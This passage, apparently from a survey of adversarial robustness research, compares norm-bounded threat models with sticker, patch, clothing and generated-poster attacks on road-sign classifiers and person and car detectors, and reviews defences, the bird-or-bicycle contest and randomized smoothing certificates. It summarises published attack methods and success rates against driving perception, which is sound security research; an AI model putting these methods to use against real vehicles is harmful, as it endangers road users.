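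To see whether the second mistake occurs in practice, they altered handwritten digits within an L∞ limit and asked 40 people to label them. One model they tested was proven to keep the correct label on at least 87% of test digits under any L∞ change of up to 0.4. On 100 digits that a program had altered within that limit, the model gave the original label 96% of the time but agreed with people only 63% of the time. One of the researchers then altered 50 digits by hand, and the model agreed with people on 12% of those.

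The proof was mathematically correct, but it guaranteed that the answer would stay the same even for many of these images where it should have changed.

The larger the ε a network was trained against, the less often it agreed with people about the altered digits. Even networks trained with ε below 0.1 agreed less often than an undefended one. Adding small rotations and shifts to the training images reduced this loss of agreement but did not eliminate it.

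Tramèr and colleagues ran these experiments on digits because no other image task had models that were robust in balls of any real size. Training at 8/255 is unlikely to make a road-sign classifier mistake an 80 for a 30, because the ball is much too small to contain both. Such mistakes would become a risk if somebody managed to enlarge the ball enough to cover stickers.

In their illustration with ordinary photographs, replacing a goldfinch with a pineapple changed one image by an L2 distance of 19, and replacing a hermit crab with a strawberry changed another by 22. Random noise of the same size was imperceptible. If the photographs were 224 pixels square, the usual size for such classifiers, the 5% sticker would change its image by about twice as much as the pineapple did.

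Tramèr and colleagues prove that finding a distance between images that always agrees with human labels is as hard as solving the classification problem. Given such a distance, anyone could label a new image perfectly by looking up the closest image whose label is known. The proof concerns only perfect agreement, so it doesn't rule out distances that are merely better than L2.

### Counting the changed pixels

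The L0 norm looks like a better fit for stickers, because it limits only how many pixels change. The limit also doesn't depend on resolution if it is expressed as a share of the image. Ji and colleagues define their attack this way, limiting the number of pixels in the sticker's outline, which covered less than 10% of the image on average.

An L0 budget can still admit changes that alter an image's meaning. The sticker covers 51 pixels of the small image and the altered digit only 20, so a budget that admits the sticker also admits the 80. On real digits, Tramèr and colleagues turned a 3 into a 5 by changing 20 pixels. Their automated L0 attack changed the label that people gave to 55 of 100 digits, and the successful attacks changed an average of 25.9 of the 784 pixels, or 3.3%. An undefended network agreed with people on 80% of those altered digits, while a network built to resist L0 changes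 agreed on 38%.

The L0 count also ignores whether the changed pixels are next to each other. A square sticker of 7 by 7 pixels can occupy 676 positions in a 32-by-32 image. The same 49 pixels, if scattered, can form about 10^84 different patterns, and nearly all of these are specks that would blur away if the camera were a few metres further back. A defence against every L0 change of this size would mostly cover attacks that nobody could carry out from the roadside.

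In *Defending Against Physically Realizable Attacks on Image Classification*, Wu, Tong and Vorobeychik (2019) found that models trained against norm-bounded perturbations gave only limited protection against stickers. They then proposed an attacker who may put one rectangle of a fixed size anywhere in the image and fill it with anything. They note that this resembles an L0 attack, but they also require the pixels to be contiguous because most physical attacks cover part of an object. A single rectangle is still a simplification, because the stop sign carried several separate stickers and the T-shirts in *Dynamic Deception* are on different people.

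Position matters at least as much as area. When Saxena and colleagues blanked out one 9-by-9 square, their normally trained small network made errors on about 3% of images if the square was at the border and on 50% to 59% if it was over the centre. The L0 norm is at most 81 pixels in both cases. *Adversarial Universal Stickers* searched for the best place to put a plain rectangle on three different signs at once. A black sticker did more damage as it grew, but a white one did the most damage at 25% by 35% of the sign's dimensions and less when it was larger.

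A pixel count from one image also does not show how the sticker will look from further away, at an angle or in poor light, and an attacker has to plan for all of these. *Transferable Physical-World Adversarial Patches Against Object Detection in Autonomous Driving* (Zhu, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) defines the attacker by a printed patch and the changes in scale, rotation, viewpoint and lighting it will undergo before it reaches the detector, and sets no norm budget.

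A rule about the size and shape of stickers can be used for proofs as well as attacks. Saxena and colleagues' certificates cover any square sticker of up to 2.4% of the image, in any position and with any content. Their training method raised the share of test images with a certificate from 4.8% to 60.0% for the larger network. However, speed limit signs for 30, 50 and 80 look the same once the digits are hidden, and with ordinary training the smaller network had no certificate for any of the 651 speed limit signs in the test.

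If a sticker completely hides the number on a sign, neither a driver nor a classifier can tell what the number was. The attack that Eykholt and colleagues had in mind leaves the word STOP legible to people but causes the classifier to misread the sign. To describe that attacker, a threat model must limit how much of the sign the sticker covers and specify which parts people must still be able to read.

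## Norm-trained classifiers tested against stickers

Adversarial training inside the usual norm ball might still help against stickers, even though stickers lie far outside it. A network that has learned to ignore faint misleading patterns may also be better at reading a sign from the parts a sticker leaves uncovered. Wu and colleagues tested this before they proposed training against rectangles, and they describe their study as the first such test for image classifiers facing attacks that cover part of an object.

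### Forty stop signs and ten faces

Their sign classifier was a small network that sorted 32-by-32 images from LISA, a set of American road signs, into 16 types. Without any defence, it labelled 98.7% of the validation images correctly, including all 40 stop signs used in the sticker test. The stickers had the same layout as the rectangles that Eykholt and colleagues put on a real sign. A second classifier recognised the faces of ten people, and in that test the attacker coloured in a pair of spectacle frames that covered 6.5% of the pixels. In both tests, the attacker knew the whole model and succeeded if the model gave any wrong answer. A program added the stickers and frames to the images, and the altered images were never printed or photographed.

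Adversarial training used L∞ budgets of 4/255 and 8/255. Training that started at 16/255 made no progress, so another version started at 4/255 and doubled the budget in stages up to 32/255. Randomized smoothing trained the networks on noisy images and used 1,000 noisy copies of each test image. The noise had a standard deviation of 0.25, 0.5 or 1, where 1 is the full brightness range.

The table gives accuracy on the 40 stop signs for the best version of each defence. More steps mean the attacker spent longer adjusting the stickers' colours.

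| Classifier | No stickers | 10 steps | 100 steps | 1,000 steps |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Undefended | 100% | 42.5% | 32.5% | 25% |
| Adversarial training, up to 16/255 | 97.5% | 57.5% | 45% | 42.5% |
| Randomized smoothing, noise 0.25 | 100% | 70% | 64.5% | 62.5% |

Most other versions of adversarial training were at best marginally better than no defence, and at 32/255 the classifier misclassified more than 90% of clean test images. Smoothing helped more, but accuracy on signs with stickers was still nearly 40 points lower than on clean signs.

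The best adversarially trained face classifier, which used a budget of 8/255, recognised fewer than 70% of unaltered faces, compared with 98.9% for the undefended network. Its accuracy fell below 40% once the spectacle attack had run for long enough. Accuracy with smoothing fell below 20% even against fairly weak attacks and was often close to zero.

With 40 test images, each stop sign accounts for 2.5 percentage points of accuracy. After 1,000 steps, the undefended classifier read 10 signs correctly and the adversarially trained one read 17. If the 40 images were a random sample of stop signs, the 95% confidence intervals would be about 14% to 40% for the undefended classifier and 28% to 58% for the adversarially trained one. These intervals overlap, so the seven extra signs are weak evidence that adversarial training helped. The interval for smoothing, about 47% to 76%, lies entirely above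 the undefended classifier's, so its gain is harder to attribute to chance. The researchers also chose the best version of each defence after seeing the results, which biases both scores upward.

A test on more images suggests that norm training gives signs some protection. Wu and colleagues designed one square patch to push any image towards a chosen label, then pasted it onto the validation images of all the other sign types. With a patch covering 10% of the image, accuracy was 58.6% without a defence and 70.2% with adversarial training. With a patch covering 20%, it was 33.1% and 51.1%. On faces, however, the same kind of training made small patches more damaging. With a patch covering 5% of the image, accuracy was 80.7% without a defence and 48.3% with adversarial training.

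### Had the training failed, or was the attack model wrong?

Either training had failed to make the networks robust even to norm-bounded attacks, which are difficult to withstand, or it had succeeded and that robustness was of little use against stickers. To find out which, Wu and colleagues attacked the same models with PGD inside the norm ball, where a failure of training would also show up.

| Attack on sign images | Undefended | Adversarial training, up to 16/255 | Gain in points |
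|---|---|---|---|
| PGD, L∞ budget 8/255 | 24.7% | 86.8% | 62.1 |
| PGD, L∞ budget 16/255 | 5.1% | 54.0% | 48.9 |
| Stickers, 1,000 steps | 25% | 42.5% | 17.5 |

The training had worked, but most of the benefit did not carry over to stickers. The contrast is sharper for smoothing on faces. With noise of 1, the smoothed classifier kept 83.0% accuracy against L2 attacks of size 3, which cut the undefended network to 3.2%, yet it failed against the spectacles. If the attacker changes every value under those frames by 0.5, the L2 norm of the change is:

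0.5 × √(3 × 0.065 × 224 × 224) ≈ 49

That is about 16 times the size of the attack the classifier withstood. Wu and colleagues conclude that norm-bounded attack models are not particularly useful against the main physical threats.

Their results for smoothing on signs fit this explanation less well. The version with noise of 0.25 gained 30 points against L2 attacks of size 1 and 37.5 points against stickers, so the full benefit carried over. Its accuracy was only 14.8% against L2 attacks of size 3, although a sticker over 5% of a sign can easily have an L2 norm of 6. The L2 attacks covered all 16 sign types and the stickers only stop signs, so the figures are not strictly comparable, but they suggest that an attacker who can alter every pixel does more damage with a small total change than one confined to a few rectangles does with a large change. If so, L2 distance alone is a poor guide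 to which attack is harder to resist.

### Training against a rectangle

Wu and colleagues then used ordinary adversarial training with their rectangle attack, which looks more like a sticker. To find the worst rectangle, a program first slides a plain grey one across the image and keeps the position that raises the loss most. PGD then adjusts the colours inside the rectangle at that position. A faster version uses the gradient to shortlist positions and tries the grey rectangle only on those.

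For signs, the rectangles measured 7 by 7 or 10 by 5 pixels, about 5% of the image. After 1,000 steps of the sticker attack, the best classifier trained with the full search classified 90.5% of stop signs correctly, and the best one trained with the shortlist classified 84% correctly. The networks had not seen this attack in training, because the real stickers were several small rectangles in a fixed layout. Wu and colleagues tried 16 versions with different shapes, search methods and numbers of PGD steps, and even the worst scored 71%, above the best result for smoothing. The advantage therefore does not depend on a single setting, though all the versions were tested on the same 40 signs.

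Accuracy across all clean validation signs fell from 98.7% to 92.5% for the version that scored 90.5% against stickers, and to 95.8% for the version that scored 84%. The first version's error rate rose almost sixfold, so an attacker looking for ordinary signs that it misreads would need about 13 tries on average instead of 76.

For faces, the rectangles used in training covered 10% of the image. Of the two rectangle shapes, the one that worked better against mid-sized patches kept accuracy at 97.8% when the patch covered 10% of the image and 81.2% when it covered 20%. Accuracy fell to 24.2% when the patch covered 25%.

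The same face classifier scored 0% against PGD with an L∞ budget of 8/255, no better than an undefended network, yet it still recognised nearly every face with a tenth of the image covered. Carlini and colleagues claim that a classifier that is not robust inside the norm ball is almost certainly not robust to realistic attacks either. This classifier may well fail against some other realistic attack, but its score inside the ball did not predict how well it would handle patches.

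Rectangle training assumes that the attacker changes one region, and the defender has to guess roughly how large it will be. The size limit stands in for the attacker's wish not to look suspicious, but nobody asked people how large a sticker would have to be before they reported it. The threat model also doesn't cover shadows, projected light or replacement signs. High accuracy against the attacks tried doesn't prove that a better search would fail. Saxena and colleagues used a related method with proofs, and their mask-aware training raised accuracy on German signs under actual patches from 73–75% to 81–86%.

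The digital stickers probably made the test harsher in one respect than printed stickers would have, because a printed sticker also has to work from many distances and angles. But the attacker could use only one sticker layout, and a different layout might have done more damage.

### A contrary result from malicious PDF files

Two of the three researchers had earlier studied the same question for malicious software, with results more favourable to norms. In *Improving Robustness of ML Classifiers against Realizable Evasion Attacks Using Conserved Features*, Tong, Li and colleagues (2017) examined programs that detect harmful PDF files. These programs turn each file into a list of features, such as whether it contains a certain kind of object. In norm-based training, an imaginary attacker changes the features directly and incurs a penalty equal to the squared L2 distance from the original.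 For yes-or-no features, that penalty is the number of features changed.

The researchers then attacked the detectors with EvadeML, a program that inserts, deletes and swaps parts of real PDF files and checks on an isolated computer that each new file still does harm. The table shows how often each detector withstood the attack across 100 malicious files.

| Detector | Undefended | Norm-based training | Training on EvadeML itself |
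|---|---|---|---|
| SL2013 (features from file structure) | 16% | 62% | 96% |
| Hidost (features from file structure) | 2% | 70% | 98% |
| PDFRate (features from file content) | 2% | 100% | 96% |

Norm-based training helped all three detectors and fully protected one, though it caused some additional false alarms. It left the two structure-based detectors well short of full protection. Tong and colleagues narrowed that gap by accounting for features that a real attacker cannot change individually without breaking the malicious code. SL2013 has eight of these among its 6,087 features. When the simulated attacker used in training had to leave such features unchanged, SL2013 withstood EvadeML on 87% of files, and Hidost withstood it on 100%.

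Training on one real attack also gave little protection against a different one. Detectors trained on EvadeML mostly scored 0% against MalGAN, which adds harmless-looking features to malicious files. Detectors trained with the norm penalty and the protected features scored 100%. This is the best argument for abstract attack models in any of these studies, because training against a simple mathematical attacker protected the detectors from attacks not used in their training.

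The PDF malware evidence supports norm budgets for road signs only in part. Someone who writes a malicious PDF has fairly direct control over its features, much as someone with access to a camera's data stream has control over pixels, but a person beside the road lacks that control. The structure-based detectors also became robust only after the researchers specified what the attacker must preserve. On a stop sign, the nearest equivalent is the word that drivers must be able to read, and a pixel norm doesn't measure whether it is legible.

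### Detectors of people and cars

Recent experiments have moved from classifiers to detectors. *PBCAT* (Li, Zhu and colleagues, 2025) provides the strongest evidence that norm training can carry over to physical attacks. It tested person detectors against a patch and two kinds of patterned clothing, one with a repeating design and one that resembled camouflage. The attacker knew each defended model and designed the pattern for it. The table shows the detectors' average precision before and after L∞ adversarial training. This score, out of 100, falls when a detector misses people or reports people who are not there.

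| Detector | Patch | Repeating pattern | Camouflage |
|---|---|---|---|
| Faster R-CNN | 37.3 → 56.1 | 0.2 → 30.5 | 0.3 → 39.6 |
| FCOS | 53.9 → 29.9 | 0.0 → 30.1 | 0.1 → 17.7 |
| DN-DETR | 2.4 → 23.5 | 0.3 → 0.0 | 2.8 → 0.1 |

L∞ training improved six of the nine scores, some of them greatly. On Faster R-CNN, none of ten defences built against patches scored above 6 on either kind of clothing. But L∞ training nearly halved the FCOS score against patches and did not improve DN-DETR's score against clothing, so a designer would need to test for the benefit before relying on it.

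Li and colleagues raised the three Faster R-CNN scores to 77.6, 60.2 and 56.4 by training on faint L∞ noise over the whole image combined with stronger patches on each object. Training on square patches alone gave 35.4, 1.6 and 0.8, about the same as no defence. Li and colleagues suggest that the faint noise prepares the detector for changes anywhere in the image without hiding the object it has to learn. Training on rectangles alone may have worked for signs because Wu and colleagues searched for the worst position and allowed larger changes, whereas Li and colleagues placed their squares at random and changed each value by at most 64/255.

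Training with norm-bounded noise can be useful even when the norm bound does not describe what the attacker can do. Li and colleagues call L∞ attacks impractical in the physical world. They judged their method by its results against patches and clothing, which is the right test for a physical threat.

### Driving software

Tests on driving software have been less encouraging. Chen, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Revisiting Adversarial Perception Attacks and Defense Methods on Autonomous Driving Systems*, retrained YOLOv8, a widely used detector, on stop-sign images altered by norm-style attacks. Its average precision on signs with stickers fell from 89.0 to 87.8 after training on the one-step attack from 2014, and to 85.6 after training on a modern form of PGD. The share of signs it found rose slightly, from 83.8% to 87.6% and 84.4% respectively. Training on stickers instead cut average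 precision against the one-step attack from 72.7 to 40.8.

This is a weak test of norm training. The stickers had done little harm to the original detector, so retraining had little room to improve its results. The researchers had also made the sticker images before retraining, so an attacker who designed new stickers for the retrained detector might have done better.

Chen and colleagues found larger benefits in OpenPilot, driver-assistance software that people can install in ordinary cars. Its model estimates the distance to the car ahead. A patch on that car caused an average error of 29.6 metres when the car was within 20 metres, and training on PGD patterns cut the error to 6.5 metres. But they had confined those patterns to the part of the image that shows the car ahead, the same region the patch covered, so the result is weak evidence about noise spread over a whole image. Training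 on a mixture of attacks also made the model much less accurate under plain random noise. It placed cars 60 to 80 metres away about 43 metres too close on average, while the original model had been almost exactly right.

A later comparison did not reproduce the benefit of smoothing for signs. MohajerAnsari and colleagues tested four newer networks on German signs with stickers, taking a vote over each network's predictions for noisy copies of a sign. Accuracy changed by between +0.4 and −6.6 points, but they had trained the networks on clean images and added noise only at test time. Adding blur and noise only during training lowered accuracy on the stickered signs by 0.9 to 6.1 points. Wu and colleagues had used noise at both stages, so the two results do not directly contradict each other.

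*AdROD* (Wu, Guo et al., 2026) drops the norm ball and assumes an attacker who can attach, project or place a visible pattern but cannot alter the digital image or change every pixel at will. Its adversarially trained baselines learned from patches, and the results show that realistic training attacks can also be too narrow. Training on patched stop signs cut the success rate of four attacks on stop signs from 38–85% to 9–19%. Attacks on people still succeeded 65–68% of the time, about as often as without a defence, and attacks on cars succeeded 50–61% of the time.

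Their own defence uses no attacks in training. It generates new variants of the detector from random numbers for each frame, so an attacker cannot know in advance exactly which variants a pattern has to fool. Each variant also shuffles the pixels within small blocks in its own way. Where the variants' outputs differ strongly for an object, the software treats this as a sign of attack and keeps the object. This held attack success to 15–22% on stop signs and 9–29% on people, traffic lights and cars. When the attacker knew the whole design except the random numbers, success on stop signs rose to at most 26%.

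Wu, Guo and colleagues also printed a patch, fixed it to a stop sign and drove towards it from 20 metres away. The undefended detector missed the sign in every frame between 8 and 4 metres, while the full defence cut average attack success over the whole approach to 2.5%. The defence did less well in a third-party security challenge with a different camera and a car moving at 20 km/h, where it cut the success rates of two patches from 72% and 76% of frames to 22% and 31%. It addresses only attacks that hide or disguise real objects, so it does not protect against a poster that the detector mistakes for a stop sign.

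## The bird-or-bicycle contest and attacks without a norm limit

A defender who trains a model on rectangles or faint noise has to guess what the attacker will change. In September 2018, two months after *Motivating the Rules of the Game* appeared, Brown, Carlini and colleagues at Google and OpenAI proposed a contest that would remove this guess by letting attackers submit almost any image. They set out its rules in *Unrestricted Adversarial Examples*. An unrestricted adversarial example is any input that people label clearly but the model labels wrongly, however far it is from a clean image.

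### The rules

A defender submits a model that labels each image "bird" or "bicycle", or abstains. An attacker wins by finding a single image that every human judge calls a bird and the model labels a bicycle, or the reverse. The model's accuracy on other images doesn't matter.

Defenders are not penalised for abstaining on an attacker's image. To rule out models that always abstain, the organisers keep a private set of clean photographs, called the eligibility set. A model may abstain on at most 20% of these and must label the rest correctly.

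Attackers receive the trained model and all its code, so they can search for errors on their own computers before submitting. The organisers publish each week's attacks, and a new defence can enter only if it withstands every earlier attack image. Half the prize money goes to teams that break defences, and the other half to the first defence that stays unbroken for 90 days after the organisers put a prize on breaking it.

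The contest rewards abstention because a system that recognises its own uncertainty can do something safer than guess. Brown and colleagues give the example of a home assistant that is unsure whom its owner wants to text and asks before sending.

### Judges in place of a norm ball

The contest does not start from labeled photographs, so people have to label the submitted images. At least three judges say whether each image contains a bird and whether it contains a bicycle. They can answer "definitely yes" or "definitely no" only if they are also confident that no other judge will disagree. An image counts if all the judges are certain that it shows a bird and no bicycle, or all are certain that it shows a bicycle and no bird.

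The judges also check that the object fills at least half the image, lies entirely within the frame, has nothing in front of it and is real. A photorealistic rendering is acceptable, but a painting or a toy is not. A bird behind a twig would not qualify, although Brown and Olsson (2018), in *Introducing the Unrestricted Adversarial Examples Challenge*, told attackers they could submit "absolutely any image of a bird or a bicycle". If the same conditions applied to stop signs, a stop sign with stickers on it would not qualify either.

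The organisers wanted the task to be as easy as possible for defenders. People can easily tell birds from bicycles, and ordinary classifiers can do it perfectly on clean photographs. If models still made confident mistakes on such clear images, nobody could blame those mistakes on debatable labels.

### A warm-up without a contest

Before the open contest, the organisers ran a warm-up with three fixed attacks. The first searched for 1,000 adversarial images within an L∞ ball by estimating the gradient from small changes in the model's output. The second searched for 100 images close to the originals in the L2 norm by moving along the boundary between the model's two answers. The third applied a grid of rotations and shifts to 1,000 images.

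The results table in the project's repository, *unrestricted adversarial examples*, gives accuracy at 80% coverage, which means a fifth of a model's answers can be left out of its score.

| Model | Submitted | Clean images | Rotations and shifts | L∞ attack | L2 attack |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Undefended network trained on the contest's images | Oct 2018 | 98.8% | 49.5% | 2.5% | 8.0% |
| Undefended network trained on ImageNet | Sept 2018 | 100% | 92.2% | 1.6% | 4.0% |
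| Zhang and Li's defence | Jan 2019 | 100% | 99.5% | 100% | 95.0% |
| Qin and Uesato's defence | Dec 2019 | 100% | 100% | 100% | 100% |

A perfect score is weak evidence of robustness here, because defenders knew the attacks in advance. Brown and colleagues had demonstrated this with a three-line defence that completely stopped both norm attacks. It added random noise to the image, which kept shifting the boundary that the L2 attack followed, and rounded the model's output to 0 or 1, which hid the gradient from the L∞ attack. An attacker who adapted to this defence would probably get past it. Nothing in the results suggests that Qin and Uesato relied on such tricks, but only an open contest could have tested their model against attackers who had studied it.

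There is no sign that the open contest ever took place. In late 2025 the repository still carried a notice that the team was checking Qin and Uesato's entry and preparing to launch the full version. The code was last changed on 17 September 2020, according to a listing of the project, which now appears under Open Philanthropy's account as *unrestricted adversarial examples*. So nobody knows whether any model could have survived 90 days. The project was meant to move research away from norm balls, but its results cover only two norm attacks and one set of rotations.

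### Images made from scratch

Other researchers carried out attacks of the kind the contest would have allowed. Song, Shu and colleagues (2018) point out in *Constructing Unrestricted Adversarial Examples with Generative Models* that an attacker could make a new stop sign, rather than deface an existing one, with a different font or a smaller size that people still recognise but a classifier misclassifies.

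They tested the idea on simpler images, mainly handwritten digits. They trained a generative model that turns a list of random numbers and a requested digit into a new picture of that digit. The attack adjusts the random numbers until the target classifier gives a wrong answer, while a separate classifier checks that the picture still resembles the requested digit. Five people then label each picture, and the majority label is taken as correct.

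One of the classifiers that Song and colleagues attacked was certified for 94.2% of test digits against perturbations of up to 0.1. They generated 10,000 digits that this classifier got wrong, and people confirmed that 88.8% showed the intended digit. For another certified classifier, the figure was 86.6%. Because the test included only pictures that the classifier got wrong, these figures measure how often the generator produced a valid digit, not how often the classifier fails on new digits. The attack still found thousands of clear errors without contradicting the certificate.

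The generated digits were harder to spot than heavily perturbed ones, but people could still usually tell them from real digits. In attacks on the stronger certified classifier, people shown a generated digit beside a real one picked out the generated digit 78.2% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. They picked out digits altered by PGD 87.6% of the time when the perturbation budget was large enough for PGD to succeed about as often as the generated digits.

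The errors were also fairly specific to the model attacked. Digits generated to fool an adversarially trained network fooled it every time by construction, but a normally trained network of the same design labelled 95.1% of them correctly. An attacker without access to a car's model would need images that fool many models.

### Attacks the model has not trained on

An easier way to test a model against unexpected attacks is to collect many kinds of attack and keep them out of training. *Transfer of Adversarial Robustness Between Perturbation Types* (Kang, Sun and colleagues, including Brown, 2019) compared five kinds on photographs from 100 ImageNet classes. Training against strong elastic distortions, which bend the image as if it were printed on rubber, made models better at resisting those distortions and worse at resisting every other kind.

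The group then built a larger test. Kang, Sun and colleagues (2019), in *Testing Robustness Against Unforeseen Adversaries*, added simulated fog, simulated snow and other patterns, and let the attacker optimise each one. Light snow with carefully chosen flakes exposed more errors than heavy random snow. For each attack, they compared a model's accuracy with the best accuracy that training on that same attack could achieve:

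score = 100 × (sum of the model's accuracies at six strengths) / (sum of the best accuracies at those strengths)

They averaged this score over six attacks that the norm-trained models had not seen.

| Training | Clean accuracy | Score on L∞ attacks | Score on unseen attacks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 86.7% | 7.3 | 14.0 |
| L∞, budget 4/255 | 83.9% | 72.1 | 42.3 |
| L∞, budget 16/255 | 74.5% | 89.1 | 37.5 |
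| L∞, budget 32/255 | 70.8% | 88.1 | 31.8 |
| L2, budget 9.4 | 76.8% | 79.6 | 50.7 |

L∞ training at 4/255 tripled the score on unseen attacks, which supports using norm training as a starting point. But raising the budget to 16/255 improved the L∞ score by 17 points and lowered the score on unseen attacks by almost 5, so a researcher who looked only at L∞ results would have chosen the model that did worse on unseen attacks. The best L2 model did better on unseen attacks than any L∞ model, though one of the six unseen attacks used the closely related L1 norm.

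*Testing Robustness Against Unforeseen Adversaries* (Kaufmann, Kang and colleagues, 2019) enlarges the test to 19 attacks. The main score is now plain accuracy under eight of them. ResNet-50, a common image classifier, scored 1.6% after ordinary training and 10.0% after L∞ training at 8/255. ConvNeXt-V2-large, a newer and larger network, scored 19.2% without adversarial training, though its accuracy against L∞ attacks of 4/255 was 0.0%. An L∞-trained vision transformer, another newer design, scored 25.8%. Norm training therefore seems to help a given network, but L∞ accuracy is a poor guide to how different networks compare on this test.

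These tests avoid the need for judges by keeping a budget for every attack. The budget limits the attack's parameters, such as the brightness of each snowflake, instead of the change to each pixel. Kaufmann and colleagues checked with human volunteers that the images kept their meaning at the strength used for the main score, so they could reuse the original labels. The tests cover a wider range of changes than a norm ball does, but someone still has to think of each kind of attack beforehand.

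### Road signs from a text-to-image model

Generative attacks have since moved from digits to printed objects beside a road. *T2I-Based Physical-World Appearance Attack against Traffic Sign Recognition Systems in Autonomous Driving* presents DiffSign, a method that uses a text-to-image model. Such a model starts from random noise and removes it in steps until the picture fits a written description. In DiffSign, the description is of a road sign with a feature that people rely on replaced, such as a ghost in place of the word "STOP". The program then adjusts the picture until a detector reports the chosen sign, while a second model checks that the picture still matches the replacement. This is an appearing attack, which makes the system report a sign that is not there.

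The researchers printed the pictures as posters 60 cm square and filmed them from distances of up to 30 metres. The detector reported a stop sign in 85.4% of frames in sunshine, 74.7% under cloud and 47.8% at night. It reported a false 5 km/h speed limit in at least 96.6% of frames in all three conditions. The attack succeeded in 97% of test runs on two production vehicles.

DiffSign also depended less on which detector it was designed on. In a simulation with eight detectors, it succeeded 82.7% of the time on average, although the researchers had designed the pictures on only one of them. An older method that optimises individual pixels succeeded 98.6% of the time on its own detector and 17.0% on average. The researchers do not know why the generated pictures transfer so well, but it is plausibly because the pictures keep the broad shapes and colours that many detectors use to recognise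 signs.

Defences that look for suspicious patches did not reliably distinguish these pictures from real signs. NutNet cut the attack's success rate to 44% but also cut the detection of genuine signs to 4%. NAPGuard left 97% of genuine signs detectable, but the attack still succeeded 83% of the time. An eligibility test like the contest's is useful because it would disqualify a defence like NutNet.

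The contest's two-class design would still exclude DiffSign's posters. Judges discard any image that is clearly neither a bird nor a bicycle, so an attacker gains nothing by getting a model to classify a picture of a lamp post as a bird. A road-sign contest would need to accept pictures with no sign in them to cover appearing attacks.

### What is lost without a budget

A norm budget gives researchers a number to improve. If one model is provably correct within a radius of 0.5 around an image and another within a radius of 1, the second has the stronger guarantee at that image. The contest has no radius, and a defence that fails after 89 days gets no more credit than one that fails after an hour. The organisers considered smaller prizes for shorter periods, which would give some credit for partial progress. Test suites go further by giving every model a score, though the score depends on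 which attacks the researchers chose.

No one can certify a model against every image that people would label clearly, because a proof needs an exact description of the images it covers and human judgement does not supply one. This is a loss, but a proof does not have to use a pixel norm. Saxena and colleagues proved robustness to square stickers of a stated size, which are precisely defined and which an attacker can make. For all other images, a contest can disprove a claim of safety with one picture, but it can never prove that a model is safe.

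The 90-day rule is more demanding than it may sound. The slowest model that the rules allow processes one image a minute on one graphics processor, so an attacker with one processor could test

90 × 24 × 60 = 129,600 images

in that time. Suppose these are ordinary, clear photographs. To have an even chance of making no confident mistake on any of them, a model could err on only about one in 187,000. An attacker with ten processors would push the requirement to about one in 1.9 million. Faster models would face still more tests, which gives defenders a perverse reason to submit slow ones.

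A defender might reply that this makes the contest as much a test of ordinary reliability as of security. Brown and colleagues would probably accept that, because they also wanted models that avoid accidental errors. But it would then be hard to tell from a defence's failure whether an attacker on the road could exploit the weakness.

Judging also costs money. A team may submit ten images a day, or up to 900 over 90 days, and three judges per image would mean 2,700 sets of answers. The organisers can reduce this by running the model first and showing judges only the images it gets wrong. Song and colleagues collected about 100,000 labels for their two certified classifiers, which suggests that the cost is manageable for a research project. Adversarial training may need millions of images, and asking people about every one would be much harder, so norm balls and test suites keep an advantage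 there.

Excluding ambiguous images is harder to defend on the road. No one can fairly call a model wrong when people disagree about the right answer, but an attacker could deliberately make a stop sign that only two of three judges read correctly. The contest would exclude that sign, even though most drivers would stop at it and a car that ignored it could cause a crash.

### The question for a road sign

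For a road sign, judges would need to answer "Should a driver stop here because of a sign?" rather than "Does this image contain a stop sign?" The answer to the second question is yes for a stop sign printed on a T-shirt, which drivers should ignore. The bird-or-bicycle rules avoid this problem by discarding depictions, which some attackers would use. To decide whether a driver should stop, judges would need to see the junction as well as the sign, preferably in a short video taken at driving speed.

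The rule about objects in front of the target would also have to be dropped. Judges could accept a sign with stickers on it or a branch across it as long as they agreed on what the sign required drivers to do.

Unanimity might then be too strict. In the DiffSign user study, only 90% of participants said that an unaltered stop sign was real. If each judge independently had a 90% chance of saying so, all three would agree with probability 0.9³, or about 73%, and the contest would reject more than a quarter of unaltered signs. Song and colleagues used a majority of five judges, which would accept 99%.

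A majority rule also has a drawback, because it would count most of DiffSign's pictures as successful attacks even if a fifth of drivers might brake for them too. Given the 21% of participants who took the pictures for real signs, and the same assumptions, three judges would all agree that there was no sign only 49% of the time, while a majority of five would say so 93% of the time. Trained judges and a clearer question would probably reduce the disagreement, but someone would still have to decide how much of it to tolerate.

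Abstention also has to be redefined for driving. A photo classifier can decline to answer without consequence, but a car keeps moving while its model is unsure about a sign. The car could slow down, consult a map or ask the driver to take over, but each response has drawbacks. If it brakes when its model abstains, an attacker who can trigger abstention with a poster can make it brake there. A model that abstained on a fifth of ordinary signs, as the contest allows, would make the car brake often even without an attacker. A contest for road signs would have to score what the car does when its model abstains, and count a needless stop on a fast road as a failure.

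## A norm-bounded certificate for a road-sign classifier

A certificate proves something about every image in a stated set, usually a norm ball. For a road-sign classifier with 224-by-224-pixel images, a typical ball is so small that a barely measurable change in daylight moves an image outside it.

### How random noise yields a radius

Randomized smoothing can certify a classifier of any size, because it treats the classifier as a black box. Cohen, Rosenfeld and Kolter (2019), in *Certified Adversarial Robustness via Randomized Smoothing*, proved the formula that later work builds on. The method takes a majority vote over an ordinary classifier's answers to noisy copies of the image, and the noise follows a bell curve with mean zero and standard deviation σ. The majority answer then stays the same for every perturbation with an L2 norm smaller than:

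r = (σ/2) × (Φ⁻¹(pA) − Φ⁻¹(pB))

Here pA is the probability that the ordinary classifier gives the most common answer on a noisy copy, and pB is the probability that it gives the runner-up. Φ⁻¹ turns a probability into a position on the standard bell curve, measured in standard deviations from the middle. Half the area under the curve lies below the middle, so Φ⁻¹(0.5) is 0. Φ⁻¹(0.99) is about 2.33, and Φ⁻¹(0.01) is about −2.33.

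Suppose σ is 0.5 on the 0-to-1 scale, and the classifier reads a noisy stop sign as "stop" 99% of the time and as "yield" 1% of the time. The certified radius is:

0.25 × (2.33 + 2.33) ≈ 1.16

The proof is easiest to follow with only two labels. An attacker who shifts the image by δ also shifts the whole cloud of noisy copies by δ. Cohen and colleagues consider all classifiers that answer "stop" on 99% of the original cloud and find the one least likely to answer "stop" after the shift. It has a flat boundary at right angles to the shift, 2.33σ from the original image. After the shift, it answers "stop" with probability Φ(2.33 − ‖δ‖/σ), where Φ converts positions on the normal curve back into probabilities. That probability stays above one half as long as ‖δ‖ is less than 2.33σ, which is 1.16 again. Every other classifier that meets the 99% condition does at least as well, so the bound holds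 regardless of the network used.

They also proved that r is the largest radius anyone can certify from pA and pB alone. For any perturbation longer than r, some classifier with the same two probabilities would change its prediction. So the L2 ball comes from the shape of the noise, and the derivation uses no information about attackers or road signs.

### A ceiling far below the sticker

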